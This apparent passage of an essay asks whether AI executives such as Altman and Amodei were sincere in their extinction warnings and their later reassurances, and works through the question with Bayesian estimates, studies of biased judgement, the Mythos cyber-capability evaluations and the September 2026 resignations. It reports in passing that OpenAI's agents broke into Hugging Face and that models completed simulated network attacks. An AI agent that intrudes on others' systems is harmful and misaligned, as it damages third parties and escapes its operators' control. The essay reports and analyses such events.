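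The factor of 2.5 for Altman's earlier statements comes from the probabilities used above for how long a belief lasts. If the blog post raises the probability that he believed his warning in 2015 from 50 to 90 percent, the probability that he believed it in 2023 rises from 55 to 75 percent, which multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

When overlapping evidence is counted more than once, Altman's warnings look far more sincere than his reassurance, by 76 percent to 31. But his private messages and detailed reasons come mostly from the same year as the blog post and add little to it. The cost and peers tests both favor the warnings because they are an odd way to sell AI. For the reassurance, the cost, peers and earlier statements tests mostly repeat that calm suits the head of a growing company, which the timing ratio already covers. Counting each fact once cuts the gap from 45 percentage points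 to 17.

The warnings' remaining lead depends heavily on the blog post. A reader who suspects that Altman wrote it to impress Musk or Bostrom's admirers might give the post a ratio of 1.5 instead of 2.5. His warnings would then come out at 51 percent, barely ahead of his reassurance.

If Altman's honesty in one period had nothing to do with his honesty in the other, these figures would also give a probability for each hypothesis. The most likely, at 34 percent, would be that his warnings were sincere and his reassurance was strategic. There would be a 30 percent chance that both were sincere, a 19 percent chance that both were strategic, and a 17 percent chance that the warnings were strategic and the reassurance was sincere.

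But honesty is partly a habit, so someone who misleads people one year is more likely to do it in another. Suppose this moves five percentage points from each mixed hypothesis to the two in which he was sincere both times or neither time. The hypothesis that he was sincere both times then leads with 35 percent, and Lovely's view drops to 29 percent. The numbers are too rough to choose between these two, but they show that Lovely's view is not clearly the most likely, even when the warnings score better than the reassurance.

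Amodei does better on both his warnings and his reassurance. He had pushed for caution inside OpenAI and, by his company's account, held back Claude in 2022, so his conduct counts slightly in his favour despite the pledge he later dropped. His optimistic essay was 14,000 words long and gave specific reasons, but it was conditional on everything going right, and anyone who believed the warnings could say the same. If his two statements are treated as independent, the most likely combination is that both were sincere, at 41 percent.

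### Differences that the evidence supports

Altman and Amodei were both interested in the danger before they had AI companies, and their statements from that time are a good reason to trust the warnings somewhat more. No comparable record exists for the reassurance, but that should not count against it.

The warnings also exposed the companies to more trouble. *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation*, in Alex Kantrowitz's newsletter Big Technology, argued that politicians were using the warnings of September 2026 to call for hearings and pauses just as OpenAI and Anthropic needed fast growth before going public. It concluded that if the warnings were marketing, they were "a massive failure".

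Warnings were less risky for OpenAI in 2023, when Altman could suggest rules that suited the company and Congress was in no hurry to pass any. Still, warnings can lead to strict laws, which reassurance mostly helps to prevent. Reassurance mainly risked alienating safety researchers.

The companies' advertisements support the same conclusion. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. He thinks talk of doom helps to sell AI too, but when the companies paid for airtime, they evidently chose to sound cheerful. A message that would put off consumers might still attract investors, though.

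Alexander puts more weight on the people who shared the warnings without working for the companies. He cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10 percent or more. He also mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

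This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear. It is much weaker evidence that Altman was sincere, because Kokotajlo's willingness to lose money shows only what Kokotajlo believed. The survey makes it slightly more likely that Altman meant his warning, since a well-informed executive could plausibly hold a view that half of well-informed researchers hold. But the researchers who gave lower figures support the sincerity of the reassurance in the same way, because they show that people with no company to promote can be fairly calm.

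Leaving a company doesn't remove every incentive either. Big Technology pointed out that people who speak out against AI companies can get podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, though it added that this doesn't invalidate their warnings. Such rewards may explain why some people speak publicly, but they hardly explain anonymous survey answers.

### Experience and missing dates

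Two other differences favour the reassurance. One is that it came later, so the speaker had seen more of what AI does.

Altman's revised jobs forecast shows how experience can change a prediction. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by 2026 than it did, and he admitted that his intuitions had been "just off". The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* remarked that both men had softened their tone just in time for their companies' stock offerings. The timing is suspicious, but an honest forecaster would have had to make the same correction that spring, regardless of his company's financial interests.

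Experience provides less evidence about extinction, because nobody has yet lived with a superintelligence, but it provides some. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) endorsed a post in which Sacks observed that the leading models performed about equally well and kept overtaking one another. According to Sacks, the doomers had predicted that one model would improve itself so quickly that it left the rest behind.

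An executive who had feared that outcome had a reason to relax in 2025, but one who feared that people would lose control of AI in some other way had much less, since several companies can lose control of similar models. So Altman's calm in 2025 deserves more benefit of the doubt than his calm in November 2023. By the same standard, an executive who relaxed for Sacks's reason should have become more worried in 2026, when Amodei reported that AI was speeding up its own development.

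The other difference is that a warning without a date is hard to refute. Jones complains that technology executives said terrible risks were imminent "five years ago, three years ago, last month, yesterday", and that none of it has happened. That is a fair complaint about predictions of imminent disaster, but the extinction statement gave no date, so it has not failed. An executive who signed it without believing it ran almost no risk of being proved wrong.

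A warning is still hard to test when it comes with a date and a probability. Anthropic's head of alignment gave a chance of more than 10 percent within ten years. Suppose the chance is exactly 10 percent, spread evenly over the decade. After three quiet years, the chance for the remaining seven should have fallen only to about 7 percent. Even if the forecast is exactly right, nine times out of ten nothing will happen and people will say he raised a false alarm.

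Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* objected that nobody has any framework for assigning such probabilities, and also that critics of AI too readily dismiss the warnings as an attempt to scare people. The lack of a framework casts doubt on the forecaster's knowledge, but someone can sincerely believe a number he has more or less guessed.

Reassurance is also hard to refute. Altman gave no deadline when he wrote that "we will solve the remaining problems", and if he is wrong about extinction, nobody will survive to say so. Smaller failures can embarrass him, as the attack on Hugging Face did, but a year without a disaster does little to embarrass someone who gave an undated warning. Reassurance is therefore slightly riskier for the speaker and should get slightly more credit.

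### The cost of ignoring a true warning

Ignoring a true warning could be fatal, which is a good reason to take precautions. People sometimes argue that it's also a reason for everyone to believe the warnings, but it has no bearing on whether the speaker was sincere.

Suppose a safety law would cost $10 billion and prevent a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage. The law is worth passing if the chance of the catastrophe is above 0.1 percent. A voter who thinks the chance is 1 percent should support it. If she then learns that an executive's warning was only a sales pitch, she might lower her estimate to 0.8 percent, but she should still support the law.

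Suppose the catastrophe would do only $1 billion of damage. She should then oppose the law, but the executive is as likely to have been lying as before, because the size of the damage doesn't change the likelihood ratio unless it changes what he stood to gain.

False alarms can also do harm. If AI could cure common diseases, many people might die because a mistaken warning delayed it. That is a reason to be careful about acting on the warnings, but it doesn't make Altman's reassurance any more sincere.

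### Two inconsistent positions

Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports that in September 2026 the investor Michael Burry called the demand for slower AI self-serving and suggested that talk of danger was useful "hype & puffery" before a stock offering. Reassuring predictions of great prosperity are also useful before a stock offering, so a reader who discounts the warnings for this reason should discount those predictions too.

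The position would be consistent if warnings had always been more profitable than reassurance, because reassurance would then have gone against the speaker's interest. Nobody has shown this, and OpenAI's own revenue chief told her staff the opposite.

Sacks applied the test of conduct to Amodei that same month. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reported that he told CBS News it made no sense for Amodei to run a company building advanced AI if he thought it would end humanity. Sacks also noticed that politicians could gain by stirring up fear in an election season. But calming people down could also benefit politicians who wanted AI to advance quickly, including the president he had advised. Sacks's observations about competing models support his view better than his suspicions do, because they don't depend on anyone's motives.

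People who trust every alarming statement and doubt every calm one make the opposite mistake. Alexander writes that Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world and great companies was the only time Altman was ever "completely 100% honest". But Altman had already proposed an AI laboratory to Musk when he made the remark, so it is weaker evidence than his February blog post. Alexander also writes that Altman lied constantly to Amodei. If that is true, it is a reason to doubt Altman's warnings as well as his reassurance.

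Newton's argument has a similar weakness. He took the unsettling ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find flaws in old software as proof that the chief executives had been honest. Mythos shows that they were right about some new risks, but they would have looked just as right if they had made up the danger to sell their products.

He also thought Altman's call for calm sounded insincere, partly because OpenAI had fought attempts to regulate it. But that lobbying is more consistent with the reassurance than with Altman's 2023 request for a licensing agency.

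## What would a consistent standard require?

Burry, Sacks, Alexander and Newton all looked harder for faults in the statements they disagreed with than in the ones they liked, though perhaps not on purpose. Psychologists have studied this habit since the 1970s and have found a simple question that seems to reduce it.

### Why people judge unevenly

In the best-known experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper (*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, 1979) chose 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. Each student read about two studies that the researchers had made up, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't.

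One of the invented studies compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty. The other compared states that had it with states that didn't. Half the students read that the before-and-after study had found a deterrent effect, and the other half read that it had found none. So if students on both sides preferred the study that supported their view, a better method couldn't be the only reason.

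The students saw criticisms of each study and replies to them, then rated how well the researchers had done their work on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty gave an average of 1.5 to the study that agreed with them and −1.6 to the one that didn't. Opponents gave an average of −0.3 to the study that agreed with them and −2.1 to the other.

Lord and colleagues also found that each side reported stronger opinions after reading this mixed evidence. That result has held up less well. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that such polarization happens, but infrequently. When political scientists repeated the 1979 experiment online in 2014, supporters and opponents again gave better ratings to the study they agreed with. But when the researchers randomly varied the mix of evidence people read, both sides moved towards the evidence they were given,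 so people can evidently learn from a study even while criticizing its quality.

People are poor judges of their own fairness. Jonathan Koehler asked graduate students in the sciences to assess research reports on two invented controversies. Most said that a study's result should not affect their opinion of its quality, and that it had not. They were as biased as those who admitted that the result might have influenced them. So a critic's assurance that he would have been just as hard on the other side is weak evidence.

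In 1984 Lord and Lepper, now working with Elizabeth Preston, used the death penalty studies again to test ways to reduce bias. They gave one group of students the original instructions, told a second to be as objective and fair as they could, and asked a third to consider whether they would have made the same judgements if the same study had produced the opposite result. The first two groups still favoured the study they agreed with, but the third did not. A second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, also found that considering the opposite worked better than trying to be fair.

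The researchers thought their students had lacked a method more than good intentions. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review of such techniques, describes less flattering explanations for why they work. People who imagine an opposite outcome may just average the two, or become less certain and give a more moderate answer. That would be a bad way to judge Altman, because a reader who gave everything he says a 50 percent chance of being sincere would avoid favouring either side only by ignoring the evidence.

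In *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (Slate Star Codex, 2014), Scott Alexander gave the name "isolated demand for rigour" to a strict standard that someone applies only when it suits them. He imagined the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, who taught that nobody steps into the same river twice, as a cattle thief in the Old West. When a rancher catches him, Heraclitus argues that the cow has changed and so isn't the one the rancher bought. But when he puts the profits in a bank, he expects the banker to recognize him the next day.

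Alexander's other example is closer to the arguments about AI executives. A government "Science Czar" rejects a study that favours the minimum wage because its statistics aren't strict enough. He rejects a better one because it shows only a correlation, and then a huge randomized trial because other teams might not have published their results. Then he accepts a study of six restaurants in Ohio that counts against the minimum wage, though its result could easily be chance. Each of his objections is reasonable on its own, so his bias is visible only when you compare how he treated the different studies.

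Alexander suggests trying an argument on something else to see if it still seems to work. He writes that if he had known nothing about probability, he would have checked a mathematical argument for the truth of the Gospels by seeing whether it worked equally well for Mormonism. In the same way, an argument about the sincerity of the 2023 warnings can be tried on the later reassurance, and vice versa.

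A good standard has to be consistent, but it also has to rate some statements as more credible than others. Someone who disbelieves everything executives say is consistent, but he gives Altman's blog post from before OpenAI existed no more weight than a slogan from last week.

### Six rules

These rules are meant to correct the mistakes that both sides have made:

1. Judge one speaker and one claim at a time.
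2. List what the speaker could gain from alarm and from calm on that date.
3. Decide beforehand what would count for sincerity and what would count against it.
4. Ask whether the same fact would persuade you if the message were reversed.
5. Allow for mixed motives.
6. Use other evidence to decide whether the statement is true.

Altman, Sutskever and Legg signed the same sentence about extinction but left very different records, so a charge against "the AI companies" is too vague to test. Each claim also needs to be judged separately, because Altman's mistake about office jobs shows very little about whether he believed his warning of extinction.

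Critics tend to list only the gains that support their case. Those who call the warnings hype mention that they attract recruits and publicity but not that they risk bringing regulation, while those who distrust the reassurances mention investors but not the safety researchers who might be driven away. Some critics say that the companies profit whatever they say, but this weakens the critics' own case. A company that gained equally from warning and reassuring the public would have no reason to lie about which message it believed, so its choice would be more informative than that of a company that gained from only one.

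Deciding beforehand what would count as evidence stops a critic from treating every possible event as proof of what he already believes. A critic who dismissed the training pauses of 2026 as publicity, but would have called the companies hypocritical if they hadn't paused, had already made up his mind. Suppose instead that a reader is 60 percent sure an executive believes his own warnings. She thinks there is a 50 percent chance that he will delay his next model if he is sincere and a 30 percent chance if he isn't. By Bayes' rule, a delay should raise her confidence to 71 percent, and no delay should lower it to 52 percent. She puts the overall probability of a delay at 42 percent, so her expected confidence is (0.42 × 71) + (0.58 × 52), or 60 percent after rounding. It must equal her current confidence, because if she knew she would be less confident tomorrow whatever happened, she should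 be less confident today.

Most of the evidence in this dispute is already public, so it is too late to make an honest prediction about it. The best substitute is to imagine that the company had said the opposite and consider whether critics could have used the same evidence against it. Critics connected Altman's optimistic essay "The Intelligence Age" with OpenAI's funding round. If he had published a frightening essay that week, other critics would have called it hype and pointed to the same round, so the round is little help in judging his sincerity.

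The same test applies to Altman's February 2015 blog post. If he had written then that superhuman machines were nothing to worry about, people would rightly have quoted the post against his 2023 warnings. He warned about them instead, so the post should count as evidence that the 2023 warnings were sincere.

The same tests of sincerity can lead to different verdicts on warnings and reassurances. An executive who invites regulation takes a risk that one who discourages it does not. But a critic who treats the two differently should be able to give a reason like this one and some evidence for it.

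Speakers can have mixed motives, so a reader should ask separately whether a speaker believed a statement and whether he chose its timing or wording for gain. Altman's 2015 plan to hold back a letter about regulation suggests that he could believe something and still wait for a good moment to say it.

The last rule keeps a judgement about a person from becoming a judgement about a machine. A case where outsiders could test the machine shows most clearly why that matters.

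### The Mythos dispute

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said was much better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting software flaws. It kept the model from the public and gave it to selected organisations so they could repair their systems first. Altman called this "fear-based marketing". Critics had made a similar accusation against OpenAI, saying it was seeking publicity when it withheld GPT-2.

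His accusation could mean that Anthropic had exaggerated the model's abilities, or that it had restricted the model to get attention. Outsiders can test the model's abilities without knowing anyone's motives. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, had early access to do so. *That Mythos moment*, an account by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, stresses that the institute's task was not to judge Anthropic's motives. The institute had used the same tests of hacking skill since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with older models.

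The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded in 73 percent of its attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

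But the simulated company had nobody defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute had also told Mythos to attack and given it network access. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once inside them, but could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. Mythos also failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involved industrial equipment.

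That failure did not last long. In May, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6. The institute had estimated in February that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both far exceeded that trend, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

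In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison took the institute's tests to support Anthropic's claim that Mythos was exceptionally good at identifying flaws. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, is more careful because it separates finding a flaw from exploiting one. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure exploitation and estimated that Mythos was 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead.

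The evidence on finding flaws was mixed. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 major organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for the search, and older models might also have found many of those flaws if somebody had paid to run them. Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found flaws any better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's abilities "aren't just 'hype'", but left open how much better it was at finding flaws.

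Some of the disagreement came from people judging different versions of Mythos. Some sceptics were comparing GPT-5.5 with an early version, which was about as good at hacking. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was considerably better.

So Anthropic was largely right about what Mythos could do. This slightly supports the view that it withheld the model because it believed the model was dangerous, though failed tests would have been much stronger evidence against that view. Suppose a reader begins 60 percent confident in this explanation. If it is true, she thinks outside tests had a 95 percent chance of confirming the model's abilities. If Anthropic only wanted attention, she puts the chance at 80 percent, because a leading laboratory would be more likely to boast about a model that really is strong. The successful tests should raise her confidence to about 64 percent, whereas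 failed tests should have lowered it to about 27 percent.

Alarm could benefit Anthropic by attracting large companies that wanted protection and by making it look responsible to governments. A small release would also have suited it if it was short of computer chips. But it gave up the money it could have made by selling the model to everyone, and it attracted attention from regulators. A reader could reasonably conclude that Anthropic believed the model was dangerous and was also pleased by the headlines.

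Altman's accusation deserves the same scrutiny. Anthropic is OpenAI's rival, and OpenAI's revenue chief attacked it in similar terms that month, so Altman had a motive to accuse it whether or not he believed the accusation. The motive doesn't make him wrong, and he may well have believed what he said.

OpenAI did something similar in September. It said that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on its own scale, and it limited the strongest hacking features to a small group. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. A consistent critic would have to either accuse OpenAI of fear-based marketing too or accept that it was being careful, in which case restricting a powerful hacking tool was not, alone, good evidence against Anthropic in April.

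Anthropic withheld a whole model, which cost it more sales and was more newsworthy, whereas OpenAI withheld some features of a model it was selling. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face in the meantime, which gave Altman a good reason to take such abilities more seriously. OpenAI's later conduct therefore weakens the argument he made in April, but it doesn't show that he was insincere when he made it.

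### The September 2026 warnings

The warnings of September 2026 came from several people with different interests, but critics often treated them as a single campaign. They began with Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, backed him, as did his colleagues Samuel Marks and Joe Benton. Then Amodei called for slower development, and Altman agreed. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and OpenAI was expected to do the same.

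| Speaker | Possible gain from alarm | Possible gain from calm |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Attention, and perhaps work with campaign groups | Better prospects at other AI companies |
| Hubinger, Marks and Benton | More support for safety research | A smoother share sale for their employer |
| Amodei | Influence over new laws | Fewer worries for investors |
| Altman | Not looking reckless beside Amodei | Less pressure to slow down after the Hugging Face attack |

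Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible public relations mistake or calculated marketing, weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. If the post was a mistake, alarm was bad for the offering, and Hubinger gave something up by being candid. If it was good marketing, alarm must have been expected to attract buyers, and nobody has shown that it did.

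In the spring, critics had used the planned share offerings to explain the opposite behaviour, when Altman and Amodei softened their forecasts about jobs. Jobs and extinction are different subjects, and investors might welcome reassurance about one and alarm about the other. But a critic who argues this should explain why, because otherwise critics could use the offerings to cast doubt on any statement.

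Similar warnings had also come when no share sale was near. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier departures or collective statements since 2023. Hinton left Google in May 2023, Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI a year later, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development. Anyone who attributes Coxon's post to the share sale needs to explain why it resembled these earlier statements, which had nothing to do with one.

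The size of the audience was new. Leike's resignation post had 6.1 million views and Sharma's about a million, while Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg suggests that the public was readier to listen because it had turned against data centres. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a false claim as easily as a true one, so the size of the audience doesn't show that Coxon was right. It doesn't show that Anthropic planned the episode either, since nobody could have counted on a resignation post getting a hundred times as many views as Sharma's.

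Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for making superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to have one. Under the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Williamson*, only the admission deserves extra credence, not his praise for his employer. The post might excite an investor who expects superintelligence soon, but a company about to sell shares would be unlikely to advertise that it had no plan for controlling its main product.

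Amodei's record makes the share sale an unlikely source of his fear. Axios notes that in 2025, well before the offering, he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. Anthropic was already raising private money then, so this doesn't rule out that he sounded alarmed to please earlier investors. His call to slow down was more recent, and he attributed it to the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing role in its own development. If he was sincere, both would have given him reason to speak whether or not his company was selling shares.

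Altman's agreement is harder to interpret. Amodei had spoken first, the public was frightened, and OpenAI's agents had caused the worst incident of the summer. Disagreeing would have been awkward for him, whatever he believed. Replying that there was nothing to worry about would have been riskier and would have revealed more about his opinion at the time. His agreement should therefore count as only weak evidence of what he believed, as should his calm statements to audiences that wanted calm.

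Anthropic's prospectus, which listed human extinction among the risks to its business, is also weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks. A company can get into legal trouble by leaving a risk out, and its lawyers have little reason to omit an unlikely one. The warning would have been worth including even if nobody at Anthropic was worried. The cheerful passages are weaker evidence too, since any company selling shares would include some.

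Newport was angrier in September than in June, but less inclined to blame money. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he guesses that the leaders and many of their employees believe in a kind of technological salvation. He still thinks they are sincere but wrong, which is a coherent position.

But his evidence for leaving out money as a motive is doubtful. He argues that the danger comes from agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safety checks, and that the companies could stop developing them and lose almost no expected revenue. Businesses might pay a great deal for software that can work unsupervised for days, even if they never want it to hack anything. The companies could therefore believe in salvation and also expect to make money from it.

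### Records that would help

Public statements provide only limited evidence of sincerity. Some private records would be more useful, provided readers decide how to interpret them before seeing what they contain.

The most useful evidence would be dated estimates of the danger that executives gave to their own boards or safety teams. Altman's estimates from May and November 2023 would be especially valuable. If his estimate fell sharply between those months, his calmer statements in November would look much more sincere. If it rose while he was telling reporters not to worry, those statements would look much less sincere. If it stayed the same, the change in emphasis would need an explanation other than a change of mind.

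Board minutes could help test Anthropic's and Altman's accounts of the Mythos release. If Anthropic's directors discussed the danger and the lost sales before anyone planned the announcement, that would support the company's account. If they began with the publicity, or had already decided on a small release because the company was short of chips, that would support Altman's. The absence of cynical remarks would show very little, because directors know that a court may read their minutes.

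Investor presentations from 2023 would test the charge that the warnings were hype more directly than any survey of public statements. A slide that used the danger of extinction to show how powerful the product was would be strong evidence for the charge. If the slides left extinction out while the executives were warning the Senate about AI, that would count against the warnings being a pitch to investors, though investors could reasonably object to the omission. Presentations from 2024 could show whether Altman described the remaining dangers more frankly to investors than to the public.

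Lobbying files, such as draft amendments and notes of meetings with officials, could show whether OpenAI tried to lower its own proposed licensing threshold after 2023. If it did, that would revive the theory that it wanted to shut out small rivals. The files could also show whether the company told officials in private that the danger had receded, or argued only that regulation would be expensive. The latter would be a mild reason to doubt the reassurance.

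Whoever releases such records will probably choose them to help one side. Musk's and Altman's lawyers each looked for messages that embarrassed the other man. A complete set of an executive's messages from one month would be better evidence than the ten most striking messages from ten years.

Researchers could also survey staff at several AI companies anonymously, asking for their seniority, the value of their shares and their estimate of the danger. In one of the posts that Newport quotes, Marks wrote that more senior AI employees tend to be more worried. If he is right and the fear is real, senior staff should give high estimates even anonymously. If the public warnings are mainly for show, the anonymous estimates should be much lower than the public ones, especially among the people with the most shares to sell.
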